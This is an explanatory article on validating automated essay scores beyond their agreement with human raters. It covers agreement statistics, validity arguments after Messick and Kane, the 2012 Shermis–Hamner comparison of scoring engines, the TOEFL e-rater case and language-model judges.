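# Validating automated essay scores beyond agreement with human raters

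## What is automated essay scoring, and how is its agreement with human raters measured?

Automated essay scoring is the use of computer programs to score writing, usually with the aim of matching the score a trained person would have given. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2020), a course for testing specialists, attributes the growth of automated scoring to speed and cost. In spring 2024, Texas ran 9.69 million answers from its reading and language arts tests through a scoring program, and about 72% of them received their score from the program alone (Texas Education Agency, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*). The usual evidence for trusting such scores is that they match those of human raters.

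### How people score essays

An essay is a *constructed response*, the testing profession's term for an answer that the test taker has to produce instead of choosing from a list. Testing organisations can't score it with an answer key, so they write a *rubric*, which describes what a response must show to earn each score, and train people to apply it. Under the Texas rubric, an essay can earn 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar, but an essay that gets 0 for ideas also gets 0 for conventions. When a Texas essay goes to human raters, two people score it, and an expert steps in if their scores differ by more than one point on ideas or on conventions.

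Readers disagree a good deal when they grade without a rubric. In 1961, Diederich and colleagues at Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL tests, reported that 53 distinguished readers agreed poorly when they graded 300 papers with no criteria. The readers fell into camps, the two clearest of which valued ideas and mechanics respectively.

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) describes how testing programs now try to reduce rater error. Test developers write the rubric and prepare annotated sample essays, raters train on the samples and pass a qualifying test, and supervisors keep checking their work. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (2021) also requires its high-school scorers to hold a four-year degree related to the subject. Raters still make errors. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting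 Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, lists consistent harshness or leniency, avoidance of the ends of the scale, and the halo effect, in which one good quality of an essay influences the rater's judgement of the whole. Human scoring is also expensive for large tests. More than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012, and each wrote two essays.

### How a program scores them

A *scoring engine* uses one algorithm to extract information from the text and a second to turn that information into a score. ETS calls the extracted quantities *features*. In e-rater, ETS's engine, they include measures of grammatical accuracy and vocabulary sophistication. Other engines use features that have no direct link to any element of good writing, such as whether a certain sequence of letters occurs in the essay.

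Linear regression is the simplest way to do the second step. Developers take a set of essays that people have already scored, compute the features $x_1, \dots, x_k$ of each one, and look for the weights $b_0, \dots, b_k$ in

$$M = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

that make the squared differences between the machine score $M$ and the human rating $H$, added up over all the essays, as small as possible. The same weights then score new essays. One of ETS's worked examples, an invented admissions test, predicts the human rating from ten e-rater features and forbids negative weights, so that a feature meant to indicate good writing cannot pull a score down. Writing skill enters this procedure only through the choice of features and through $H$. If the human ratings are off, the regression will faithfully reproduce the error.

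Ellis Page reported in 1966 that scores from an automated rater, the start of his Project Essay Grade, were indistinguishable from those of human raters. Several more systems followed in the 1990s. ETS has used e-rater since 1999, and *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes it as a second rater beside a person on the GMAT, the admission test for business schools. From the 2010s, researchers turned to neural networks that learn their own features from scored essays. Most recently, they have used large language models to score essays with few or no scored examples. This appeals partly because it reduces the labour of handcrafting features (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025).

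### Measuring agreement

In this invented example, a person and a machine score ten essays from each of two classes on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Class A, machine | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Class B, human | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
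| Class B, machine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

*Exact agreement* is the share of essays on which the two scores are identical, which is seven out of ten in class A. *Adjacent agreement* usually also counts scores one point apart, which brings class A to 100%.

*Correlation* measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H,M)}{\mathrm{SD}(H)\,\mathrm{SD}(M)}$$

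Class A has a correlation of 0.90. *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems* (Yannakoudakis and Cummins, 2015) notes that the weakness of correlation is that it ignores a constant error. A machine that gave every essay one point more than the human did would have a perfect correlation and an exact agreement of zero.

The *standardized mean difference* (SMD) catches that kind of error. It is the gap between the average scores divided by a standard deviation:

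$$\mathrm{SMD} = \frac{\bar{M} - \bar{H}}{\mathrm{SD}(H)}$$

In class A, the machine scores average 2.8 and the human scores average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1.02 for the human scores. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is therefore 0.29, so the machine scores are higher by almost a third of a standard deviation. Some testing programs, including Texas's, instead divide the difference in means by a standard deviation pooled from both sets of scores.

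Two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Jacob Cohen proposed *kappa* in 1960 to allow for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed exact agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if someone shuffled the machine's scores and dealt them out at random. In class A, $P_e$ is 0.26, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26), or 0.59. This version treats a miss by one point and a miss by three as equally bad. *Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) does not. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), which uses it to check AI grading of exam papers, gives the formula in terms of disagreement:

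$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \sum_{h,m} (h-m)^2\,O_{hm}, \qquad D_e = \sum_{h,m} (h-m)^2\,E_{hm}$$

$O_{hm}$ is the share of essays that the human scored $h$ and the machine scored $m$, and $E_{hm}$ is the share expected if the scores were paired at random. $D_o$ is the average squared gap between the two scores, and $D_e$ is the same average under random pairing. The published version also divides every squared gap by $(L-1)^2$, where $L$ is the number of points on the scale, but that factor cancels when $D_o$ is divided by $D_e$. In class A, the two scores differ by one point on three essays, so $D_o$ is 0.3. Pairing every human score with every machine score gives a $D_e$ of 2.1. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.3/2.1, or 0.86.

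| Statistic | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70% | 80% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.90 | undefined |
| SMD | 0.29 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0 |
| QWK | 0.86 | 0 |

The class B machine gives every essay a 3, which it could do without reading any of them. It still has higher exact agreement than the class A machine and a perfect SMD, because the human gave a 3 to eight out of ten essays. With scores this concentrated, the agreement expected by chance is already 80%. ETS warns that agreement rates are higher when scores are concentrated and the scale is short, so the same percentage on two tests does not imply equal accuracy.

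The class B machine does poorly on QWK, which is a good reason for the statistic's popularity. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, name QWK and the SMD among the most widely used statistics in the field. But every form of kappa depends on the distribution of scores as well as on how often the raters agree. Yannakoudakis and Cummins give the example of a program that agrees with the human on 80 of 100 pass-or-fail decisions. Kappa is 0.60 if the human passes half the essays, but it can drop to 0.49 if the human passes 80 of them, even though the agreement is unchanged. They see this as a defect, though they grant that a measure should penalise a program that always gives the most common score.

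QWK also depends on the length of the scale. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena give an example in which one rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 2, 1 and 3, which gives a QWK of 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to 0.78, although they still disagree about the same two essays by the same amount. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, found that small or unbalanced sets of essays can also make QWK unstable or misleading. A QWK is therefore hard to interpret without the table of scores used to calculate it.

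### The vocabulary of validity

All of these statistics compare one set of scores with another. Educational measurement has a separate vocabulary for discussing what the scores mean.

The *construct* is the ability or quality that a score is meant to reflect. For an essay test, it might be the ability to argue a position clearly in writing. *Construct-irrelevant variance* is any difference between scores that comes from something other than the construct. If students type their essays against the clock, for example, slow typists may score lower than equally good writers who type fast. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a score leaves out an important part of the construct. An engine that measures only grammar and spelling would give a muddled argument the same score as a good one if both essays were equally correct in those respects.

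*Reliability* is the consistency of scores across raters, occasions and versions of a test. An essay that gets a 4 from one trained rater and a 2 from the next has an unreliable score. The classical theory treats each rating $X$ as the sum of a true score $T$ and a random error, where the *human true score* is the average rating that the essay would get from all possible trained raters. Reliability is then the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true scores:

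$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Unreliable human ratings limit how high any agreement statistic can go. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, simulated essays with known true scores from 0 to 10 and added random error to the ratings. When the error had a standard deviation of 2 points, two simulated raters reached a QWK of 0.68 with each other. A machine that always output the true score reached 0.89 against the average of their ratings. So a QWK below 1 may reflect noise in the human ratings as well as mistakes by the machine.

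*Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score. It is a property of that use rather than of the test. A university may have good evidence that a timed essay shows which new students need a course in basic composition, but it would need different evidence to use the same score to predict who will finish a dissertation. Reliable scores are not necessarily valid, since a program that gives every essay a 3 is perfectly consistent but cannot distinguish strong essays from weak ones.

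### Language models as judges

Machine ratings now need checking well outside schools too. A *language-model judge* is a large language model that developers prompt or train to rate texts or to choose the better of two, and very often the texts are the outputs of other models. Researchers use such judges because there is too much text for people to read. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of how AI models respond to requests that bear on research integrity, uses some 20,000 judged responses. Judges also rate legal consultations in *DLawBench* (2026), proposed scientific laws in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), and undesirable behaviour by AI models in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026). In all four studies, the researchers checked the judge by comparing its labels with people's. They typically ask whether the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each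 other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the kappas are 0.71 between judge and people and 0.76 among people. This standard can be low if people often disagree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, reports 0.52 between judge and human for one of its categories and 0.54 between two experts, so even the experts had trouble applying that category.

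The class B problem occurs in real data. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a judge that labeled whether responses contained a faithful description. Its labels matched those of the human authors on 102 of 105 responses, but it had called every response faithful and so missed all three inaccurate ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found a milder case in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be better English than the other. A panel of language models agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but it identified only 11% of the faulty pairs, compared with 44% for the five people.

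## Why can a score agree with human raters and still be invalid?

A testing program that validates its scoring engine by agreement alone is relying on three assumptions:

1. The human ratings are a valid measure of writing skill.
2. Machine scores that correlate highly with those ratings measure the same construct.
3. The remaining disagreement is harmless, because it resembles the disagreement between two human raters.

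Any of these can be false while the agreement statistics look excellent.

### The human ratings may be wrong

Testing programs monitor raters largely by checking how well they agree with each other and with benchmark scores. Bennett and Zhang (2016), in *Validity and Automated Scoring*, point out that this is called "interrater agreement", not "interrater validity". Raters who want to look reliable can stick to the middle of the scale, where they will often match another rater by chance. Others may score by a feature that is quick to see and tends to accompany good writing, such as essay length. Bennett and Zhang had only anecdotal reports of such shortcuts in American state school tests, because most research on how raters think came from other kinds of test.

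ETS notes that a mistake shared by all raters never appears as a difference between their scores. The mistake also becomes part of the human true score. If all the raters overvalue long words, a machine could predict the human true score perfectly and still overvalue them.

Bejar (2012) proposed that researchers who use ratings as a criterion should first make what he called a *first-order validity argument*. They should collect evidence about what the ratings mean, as well as about how well something else predicts them. Bennett and Zhang turned this into eight requirements, which ETS adopted in its 2021 guidance. Bennett and Zhang also looked for published evidence on each requirement for the GRE's two essay tasks. The table shows some of their findings.

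| What the evidence should show about human ratings | Some of the evidence for the GRE |
|---|---|
| Test takers use the skills in the construct, and don't lose their time to an unfamiliar text editor, for example | Extra time raised scores but did not change how they related to other indicators |
| The rubric covers the whole construct | Most of 347 graduate school staff thought the scoring guide covered the writing skills that first-year students need |
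| Raters follow the rubric | The scores a rater had just given to other essays had a very weak relation to the next score |
| Raters agree closely on several measures | Two raters correlated 0.74 on one task and 0.78 on the other, with exact agreement of 59% and 58% |
| Raters are accurate on unusual responses, including very creative ones and attempts to game the test | Two raters correlated 0.82 on essays that experts wrote to mislead a scoring engine |
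| Ratings on one task predict performance on similar tasks | Two essays of the same type by the same person correlated 0.62 on one task and 0.51 on the other |
| Ratings relate to other measures as theory predicts | Scores correlated 0.34 with grades in writing courses and 0.11 with grades in the student's main subject |
| All of this holds across important groups | For people who took the test in China, two raters correlated only 0.40 and 0.44 |

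Some of this evidence is rather weak. Raters who are hardly swayed by the previous essay may still be ignoring the rubric, and two raters can agree about a trick essay because it fooled them both. Yet the GRE is well researched, whereas Bennett and Zhang found no American state school test with a published research base of any size. They concluded that human ratings should not be the only criterion for judging machine scoring, and arguably not even the main one.

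Flawed human ratings can also make a good machine look bad. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* (2019) describes a hypothetical task in which students use a table of facts to defend a choice of energy source. A rater who enjoys a student's humour, or shares the student's opinions, may overlook missing facts. A machine that ignores the humour would give a score that differs from the rater's but follows the rubric more closely.

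### Correlated scores can measure different things

Even if the human ratings are valid, a high correlation with them does not prove that the machine measures the same construct. ETS gives the example of reading and mathematics tests, whose scores often correlate highly when both tests are reliable. Nobody would report a mathematics score as a reading score, though. A student who spent the summer on algebra should improve in mathematics without reading any better.

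Martin O'Leary, a glacier scientist who entered an essay-scoring contest in 2012, noticed that graders generally gave no extra credit for sophisticated vocabulary but that the number of commas was "a very strong predictor of score". He therefore dropped his plan to look for rare words and had his program count punctuation marks. According to Bennett and Zhang, he came sixth with an average QWK of almost 0.80, less than 0.02 behind the winners. Good writing may well have more commas, since complicated sentences need more of them, but a student who learned about this program could add commas to a bad essay to raise its score.

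The correlation can also hide construct underrepresentation. Attali, one of the developers who described e-rater in 2006, accepted in 2013 that a machine that could not read an essay could not assess the quality of its argument. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (Perelman, 2017), a report on plans to automate the marking of Australia's national school writing test, quotes a passage in which he recommends using automated scoring mainly to complement human raters. An engine that cannot assess arguments could still produce scores that correlate well with those of people who do, as long as the students who argue well are mostly the ones who also write correct sentences. It would wrongly score the students who can do only one of these.

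### Machine errors can depend on the writer

ETS explains why a machine that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other can still be worse than another human rater. Some raters are harsh and some have odd preferences, but if a testing program assigns essays to raters at random, only chance can connect a rater's quirks with the characteristics of the writing. An engine applies the same rules to every essay, so if those rules reward something irrelevant, the same kind of writer benefits every time.

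Suppose that the true scores $T$ of a group of writers have a variance of 1, and that each human rating $H$ adds a random error with a variance of 0.25. The ratings then have a variance of 1.25. Two raters have only $T$ in common, so the covariance of their ratings is 1 and their correlation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25}\,\sqrt{1.25}} = 0.8$$

Machine A behaves like another human rater. It gives each essay its true score plus a random error $e$, also with a variance of 0.25. Machine B makes no random errors, but it rewards a habit $L$ that has nothing to do with writing skill, such as a fondness for long words:

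$$A = T + e, \qquad B = T + 0.5L$$

$L$ is standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it is unrelated to both $T$ and the raters' errors. The term $0.5L$ therefore has a variance of 0.25, the same as the random error in machine A. Both machines' scores have a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 1 with a human rating, so both correlate 0.8 with it.

The other agreement statistics don't distinguish the two machines either. If $L$ and all the errors follow a normal distribution, the pairs of human and machine scores have the same distribution for both machines, so exact agreement, SMD and QWK would be the same, apart from sampling error.

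Suppose a writer memorises a list of long words and raises $L$ by two standard deviations. Machine A adds nothing to the writer's score, while Machine B adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. That point is one standard deviation of true scores, the difference between an average writer and one who is better than 84% of the group.

A longer test widens the gap between the two machines. If everyone writes four essays, and $T$ and $L$ stay the same from one essay to the next, machine A's random errors partly cancel out. The variance of its average error falls to 0.0625, and its average score correlates 0.97 with $T$. Machine B makes the same error on all four of a writer's essays, so its correlation with $T$ stays at 0.89.

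Developers can detect the problem with machine B by measuring $L$ separately and correlating it with the gap between machine and human scores. The correlation is 0.71 for machine B and zero for machine A. ETS suggests studying such differences between human and automated scores as additional evidence. But developers can run this check only if they already suspect a particular habit, or at least have a measure related to it.

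### The 2012 comparison of scoring engines

The best-known claim that machines had caught up with human raters came from Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner in 2012. They analysed part of a competition that the Hewlett Foundation had organised with two groups of American states planning new school tests. Seven testing companies, Carnegie Mellon University and the company MetaMetrics each entered an engine in that part. The data were 22,029 responses to eight writing tasks from six states. The engines trained on some of these and then scored 4,343 new ones. Shermis and Hamner concluded that automated scoring could, overall, produce scores similar to human ones. Shermis's university went further in a press release, reporting "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

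Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that the data did not support this. His main complaint in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, first published in 2013, was that the study never defined the writing skill it was supposed to examine. In four of the eight tasks, the rubric rewarded understanding of a text rather than writing ability. One task asked students to describe the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed them. Perelman thought a program that counted key words and phrases could score these answers quite well. In five of the eight tasks, the average response was also shorter than 175 words. The texts had lost their paragraph breaks, so no engine could use paragraphing to judge how an essay was organised.

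He also objected to how the study measured agreement. It compared the human raters with each other but the machines with a "resolved score", which combined the two ratings differently from task to task. For four tasks, this was generally the higher of the two ratings, so an engine could increase its measured agreement by rounding up borderline essays. For three others, it was the sum of the ratings. Summing also favours the machine, because some of the human error cancels out. Machine A in the example above correlates 0.80 with one rater but 0.84 with the average of two, so it would seem to outperform the humans even though it is only as accurate as they are.

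Only one task allowed a fair comparison. Its resolved score was the first rater's score, which both the second rater and the engines had to match. For ideas and style, the second rater matched it on 76% of essays, compared with 55% to 70% for the nine engines. For grammar and spelling, the second rater matched it on 73% and the engines on 55% to 69%. The task was a traditional persuasive essay, arguably closer to what people mean by essay scoring than most of the other tasks, but it is only one task.

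Bennett and Zhang compared the median engine with human raters on every task, counting the task with two separate scores twice. The engine did worse on exact agreement in seven of the nine comparisons, but on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) it did better in five and worse in four. The results differ because QWK penalises one-point errors only lightly, although Bennett and Zhang consider such errors significant on a four-point scale. The larger gaps in QWK still mostly favoured the human raters, who led by at least 0.10 in 18 of the 81 comparisons with individual engines, while the engine led by that much in two.

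Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in 2013 that Perelman's criticisms were mostly unsound and that the critics were doing little research of their own. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, and said this was one of the conditions he had accepted to test the companies' software. Perelman had criticised the lack of statistical tests because, with nine engines and several measures, a few engines were bound to do well by chance. Perelman later reported that Shermis, in a printed reply in 2014, disputed how much the objection to resolved scores mattered.

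Shermis's recommendations were more cautious than the press release. In a passage quoted by Ohio's Joint Education Oversight Committee (2018), he suggested using the best engines as a second reader on high-stakes tests and possibly as the first reader on low-stakes ones, pending further validity studies. He added that the technology could not yet determine whether a student had made a good argument.

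Perelman, and Bennett and Zhang, have the stronger case against the claim of near-identical accuracy. But even a perfect tie between the engines and human raters would not have shown whether the engines could assess writing. On exact agreement, the engines compared best with people in two tasks described in their own materials as reading tests, one of them the airship question.

### What agreement is good for

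Agreement with human raters still matters. ETS describes it as by far the most important evidence that automated scores are relevant to the construct, and says it is often the only evidence anyone provides. It matters because most of the evidence for a test's validity comes from how people design the tasks, write the rubric and train the raters, and human ratings are the product of that work. If the ratings are good, agreement with them gives an engine's scores some connection to the construct the test developers had in mind. An engine that agrees poorly with good ratings is also hard to defend, so checking agreement helps reject bad engines, even though it is not enough to approve one.

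Some researchers have therefore tried to improve the comparison with human raters. *Validating Automated Essay Scoring* (Powers, Escoffery and Duchnowski, 2015) proposes a refinement of this "gold standard", which its subtitle describes as "(modest)". In its guidance, ETS treats agreement as "only the start of the evidence" and recommends investigating what information the algorithm uses, checking that nonsense doesn't get high scores, and comparing the scores with other relevant criteria.

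Bennett and Zhang offer an explanation for why testing programs so often check only whether scores agree with human raters. Scoring engines had become more complicated, and competing companies kept their methods secret. Few of the people in charge of tests had training in language technology, so a single accuracy figure appealed to them because they could understand it and explain it to others.

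## What is a validity argument, and how is one built for a machine score?

A validity argument sets out the steps from a test performance to a decision, the assumptions behind each step, and the evidence for those assumptions. A university that treats an English writing score as a sign that an applicant can handle coursework has taken several such steps, and agreement between a machine and human raters supports only one of them. The approach comes largely from the measurement theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane.

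### From several kinds of validity to one

Testing specialists used to divide validity into separate kinds. A test had content validity if its questions covered the subject, criterion validity if its scores predicted an outcome such as course grades, and construct validity if it measured the intended trait. Developers could establish only the kind that was easiest. In *On Validity*, Lauwaert describes how the field moved from evaluating these components one by one to making a single argument that draws on all of them.

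Messick's chapter in the 1989 edition of *Educational Measurement*, the field's main handbook, did much to bring about the change. He defined validity as "an integrated evaluative judgement" of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions people base on scores (quoted in Elliot, Rupp and Williamson, 2024, *Three Interpretative Frameworks*). On this view, a correlation between essay scores and course grades is one piece of evidence about what the scores mean. Researchers have to weigh it against everything else they know, including any sign that students can raise their scores by memorising long words. Messick also included the social consequences of testing in this judgement, which some theorists dispute. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the meaning of a score and the case for using it are separate concerns.

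Messick's account gave developers little guidance on where to begin, because almost any finding about a test could be relevant. Kane's approach is more practical.

### Kane's two steps

Kane proposed his approach in 1992 and developed it further in 2006 and 2013. Developers first write an *interpretation/use argument*, which states what they want to conclude from the scores, what they want to do with them, and the inferences and assumptions this requires. They then evaluate the argument by asking whether its network of inferences is complete and coherent, and whether each inference and assumption is plausible.

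In *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, Burstein and LaFlair (2024) explain that Kane saw at least three inferences in any use of a standardised test: scoring, generalization and extrapolation. In 2008, Carol Chapelle and colleagues expanded these to six for the TOEFL, ETS's test of English as a foreign language. They called the scoring inference "evaluation".

| Inference | What it assumes about a TOEFL essay |
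|---|---|
| Domain definition | The task calls for abilities that students need at an English-speaking university |
| Evaluation | The score reflects the quality of this essay |
| Generalization | The writer would get a similar score on another version of the task |
| Explanation | Differences between scores come from differences in writing ability |
| Extrapolation | The score indicates how well the person writes outside the test |
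| Utilization | The score is useful for admissions, and the test has a good influence on teaching |

Not every use of a score needs all six inferences. A teacher who just wants to know whether a practice essay meets the rubric needs only evaluation, but a university that uses the score for admissions needs all six. Kane states the general principle in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that more ambitious claims need more support.

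Researchers should concentrate on the most doubtful inference, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an interpretation depends on four independent assumptions. Three of them have a 90% chance of being true and the last has a 30% chance. The chance that all four are true is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 \approx 0.22$$

More research on one of the strong assumptions might raise its probability from 90% to 99%, but the probability of the whole argument would only rise to 24%. Raising the weak assumption from 30% to 60% would double the total to 44%. Real assumptions are seldom independent, and nobody can put such exact numbers on them. Still, an argument can never be more probable than its weakest assumption. A testing program that already has good agreement with human raters usually gains little by collecting more evidence of it.

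### The parts of an inference

Kane and his followers describe each inference with terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Here are those terms applied to the evaluation inference, with e-rater as the rater.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The facts at the start | E-rater gave this essay a 4 |
| Claim | The conclusion | The essay deserves a 4 under the rubric |
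| Warrant | The general rule that leads from the data to the claim | E-rater gives higher scores to essays that meet the rubric better |
| Backing | The evidence for the warrant | E-rater's scores for new essays agree closely with those of trained raters |
| Rebuttal | A circumstance in which the warrant fails | The writer padded the essay with memorised sentences |

The claim of one inference becomes the data for the next. Once the university accepts that this essay deserves a 4, it can ask whether the writer would earn a 4 on other topics, and then whether someone who does so will write acceptable coursework.

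Agreement studies tend to leave out the rebuttal. Martin O'Leary's punctuation-counting program had strong backing in its agreement with human raters, but a bad essay with added commas would have been a rebuttal. Backing from a large sample of ordinary essays cannot rule out a rebuttal that applies to unusual ones, so someone has to look for those essays or write them.

### Five sources of evidence

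Kane's approach doesn't say what kinds of evidence to collect. Most testing programs take these from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidelines of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The 2014 edition names five sources. Applied to a machine-scored essay, they could include the following:

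- **Test content.** Experts judge whether the prompts, the rubric and the engine's features cover the writing skills in the construct.
- **Response processes.** Researchers study how people plan and write their essays, and how raters or the engine arrive at a score.
- **Internal structure.** Researchers check whether the parts of the test relate to each other as theory predicts.
- **Relations to other variables.** They compare the scores with outside measures, such as grades in writing courses.
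- **Consequences of testing.** They find out what happens when people use the scores, for instance whether teachers start drilling students in whatever the engine rewards.

Evidence about internal structure is harder to collect for essays than the other kinds of evidence. Researchers usually study internal structure by comparing test takers' answers to many separate test items, but *Testing Standards for AI-based Scores in Automated Essay Scoring* notes that an essay does not consist of test items. With an engine such as e-rater, researchers can instead study the features it measures, as Attali and Burstein did in 2006 using factor analysis, which groups measures by how strongly they correlate. An engine that turns the text directly into a score does not provide such a set of measures.

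The five sources are kinds of evidence, while Kane's inferences are the steps in an argument that need evidence. An inference may need several kinds of study, and each study can also support other inferences. *Evidence for test validation* (Sireci & Benítez, 2023) is a practical guide to planning such studies.

The 2014 edition of the *Standards* has no separate section on technology-based tests. According to *Technology-Based Assessment* (Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo, 2025), the same standards of validity, reliability and fairness apply to them as to other tests. Respondents to a survey of NCME members asked for standards on technology-based testing and for coverage of AI and automation (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*).

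The *Standards* are being revised. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee members in June 2024. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on the revised foundations chapters for April 10, 2026. In another session, AERA and NCME invited comments on major changes to the operations chapters, which include scoring. NCME's *Testing Standards* still presents the 2014 edition to the public.

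### How a scoring engine affects the whole chain

In a 2002 article in *Applied Measurement in Education*, Brian Clauser, Michael Kane and David Swanson argued that the criteria for judging validity are the same whether a person or a machine does the scoring. But they held that automated scoring raises special issues throughout the validity argument, not only in the evaluation inference, even though the prompt, the writer and the university stay the same. They added that these issues depend on how the scoring engine works.

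Generalization is a good example. An engine gives the same essay the same score every time, which removes one source of inconsistency, but that consistency can mislead. Take the two imaginary machines that agreed equally well with human raters, machine A with its random errors and machine B with its reward for long words. Suppose everyone writes two essays, with the same skill and the same fondness for long words in both. Machine A's scores for the first essay correlate

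$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(e)} = \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8$$

with its scores for the second. Machine B's scores correlate perfectly, because the writer carries the habit from one essay to the next. A study of consistency across prompts would therefore favour machine B, although a fifth of the variance in its scores has nothing to do with writing skill.

Machine scoring also changes extrapolation. Features that correlate with good writing in a timed test may not do so in a term paper, which the student can revise for weeks and spell-check. Test takers may also write differently once they know a machine will score them.

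Decisions based on scores can change even when the average score stays the same. When an engine predicts human ratings by linear regression, its unrounded predictions vary less than the ratings do. If the predictions and ratings correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.8 times that of the ratings. Suppose a university sets its admission cutoff one standard deviation above the mean of the human ratings. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, 16% of applicants reach the cutoff with human ratings, but only 11% do with machine scores. Developers can correct this by stretching the machine scores to match the spread of the human ratings, but stretching also enlarges the errors.

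The scoring method can also influence the design of the test, a point Bennett and Bejar (1997) made in *Validity and Automated Scoring: It's Not Only the Scoring*. If students can insert tables, figures and bulleted lists, their essays look more like the writing they do at school, but an engine may not be able to score them properly. A plain text box makes scoring easier but narrows the construct. A developer who chooses the text box to suit the engine has weakened domain definition, and no later comparison of human and machine scores will reveal the problem, because both scores are based only on the plain text.

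### The TOEFL case

When ETS considered e-rater for the internet-based TOEFL, the writing section had two tasks. In the Integrated task, test takers wrote about a reading passage and a lecture, and in the Independent task, they wrote an essay giving their own opinion. Enright and Quinlan (2010), in *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners*, examined a proposal to have e-rater supply one of the two ratings on the Independent task and a person the other. They organised the evidence for combining the two ratings under four inferences: evaluation, generalization, extrapolation and utilization.

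For evaluation, they had to show that the combined ratings provided evidence of the targeted writing skills. Agreement between e-rater and human raters supports this claim, as does the fact that a person still read every essay, since e-rater could not judge whether an argument made sense. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the TOEFL*, later added to this evidence by comparing e-rater with human raters using weighted kappas, correlations and standardized mean differences. They repeated the comparison for different demographic groups, and looked at unusual essays to decide how large a gap between human and machine scores ETS should tolerate.

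Generalization required scores to be consistent across parallel versions of the task and across raters. A 2011 ETS report, *Validation of Automated Scores of TOEFL iBT Tasks Against Nontest Indicators*, compared essays the same people had written on different prompts and found e-rater more consistent than individual human raters. This is useful evidence, but machine B would have passed the same test.

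The same report bears on extrapolation, for which Enright and Quinlan needed scores consistent with other measures of writing ability. It found that e-rater's scores and human scores had similar, moderate correlations with indicators from outside the test. This is stronger support than agreement alone, because the outside indicators do not come from the raters e-rater was trained to imitate.

Utilization, the claim that the scores are useful in educational contexts, is the hardest of the four to support with data from the test itself, because it depends on what universities do with the scores and how students prepare.

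Chapelle's list for the same test also has an explanation inference, which needs its own warrant and which Enright and Quinlan did not treat as a separate component. For machine scores, Barkaoui and Woodworth state it as the assumption that variation in the scores can be attributed to the target construct. They note that automated essay scoring is controversial, particularly because people disagree about what the scores mean and therefore about whether this inference holds. The inference would fail for Machine B, because some of the variation in its scores comes from the extra credit it gives for long words.

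The chain could break if a coaching school discovered that e-rater gives longer essays higher scores and taught its students a long introduction that fits any topic. Suppose one of these students writes an essay that deserves a 3 on the five-point scale. The human rater gives it a 3 and e-rater gives it a 4, so the average is 3.5. If ETS called in another rater only when the scores were more than one point apart, nobody would review the essay.

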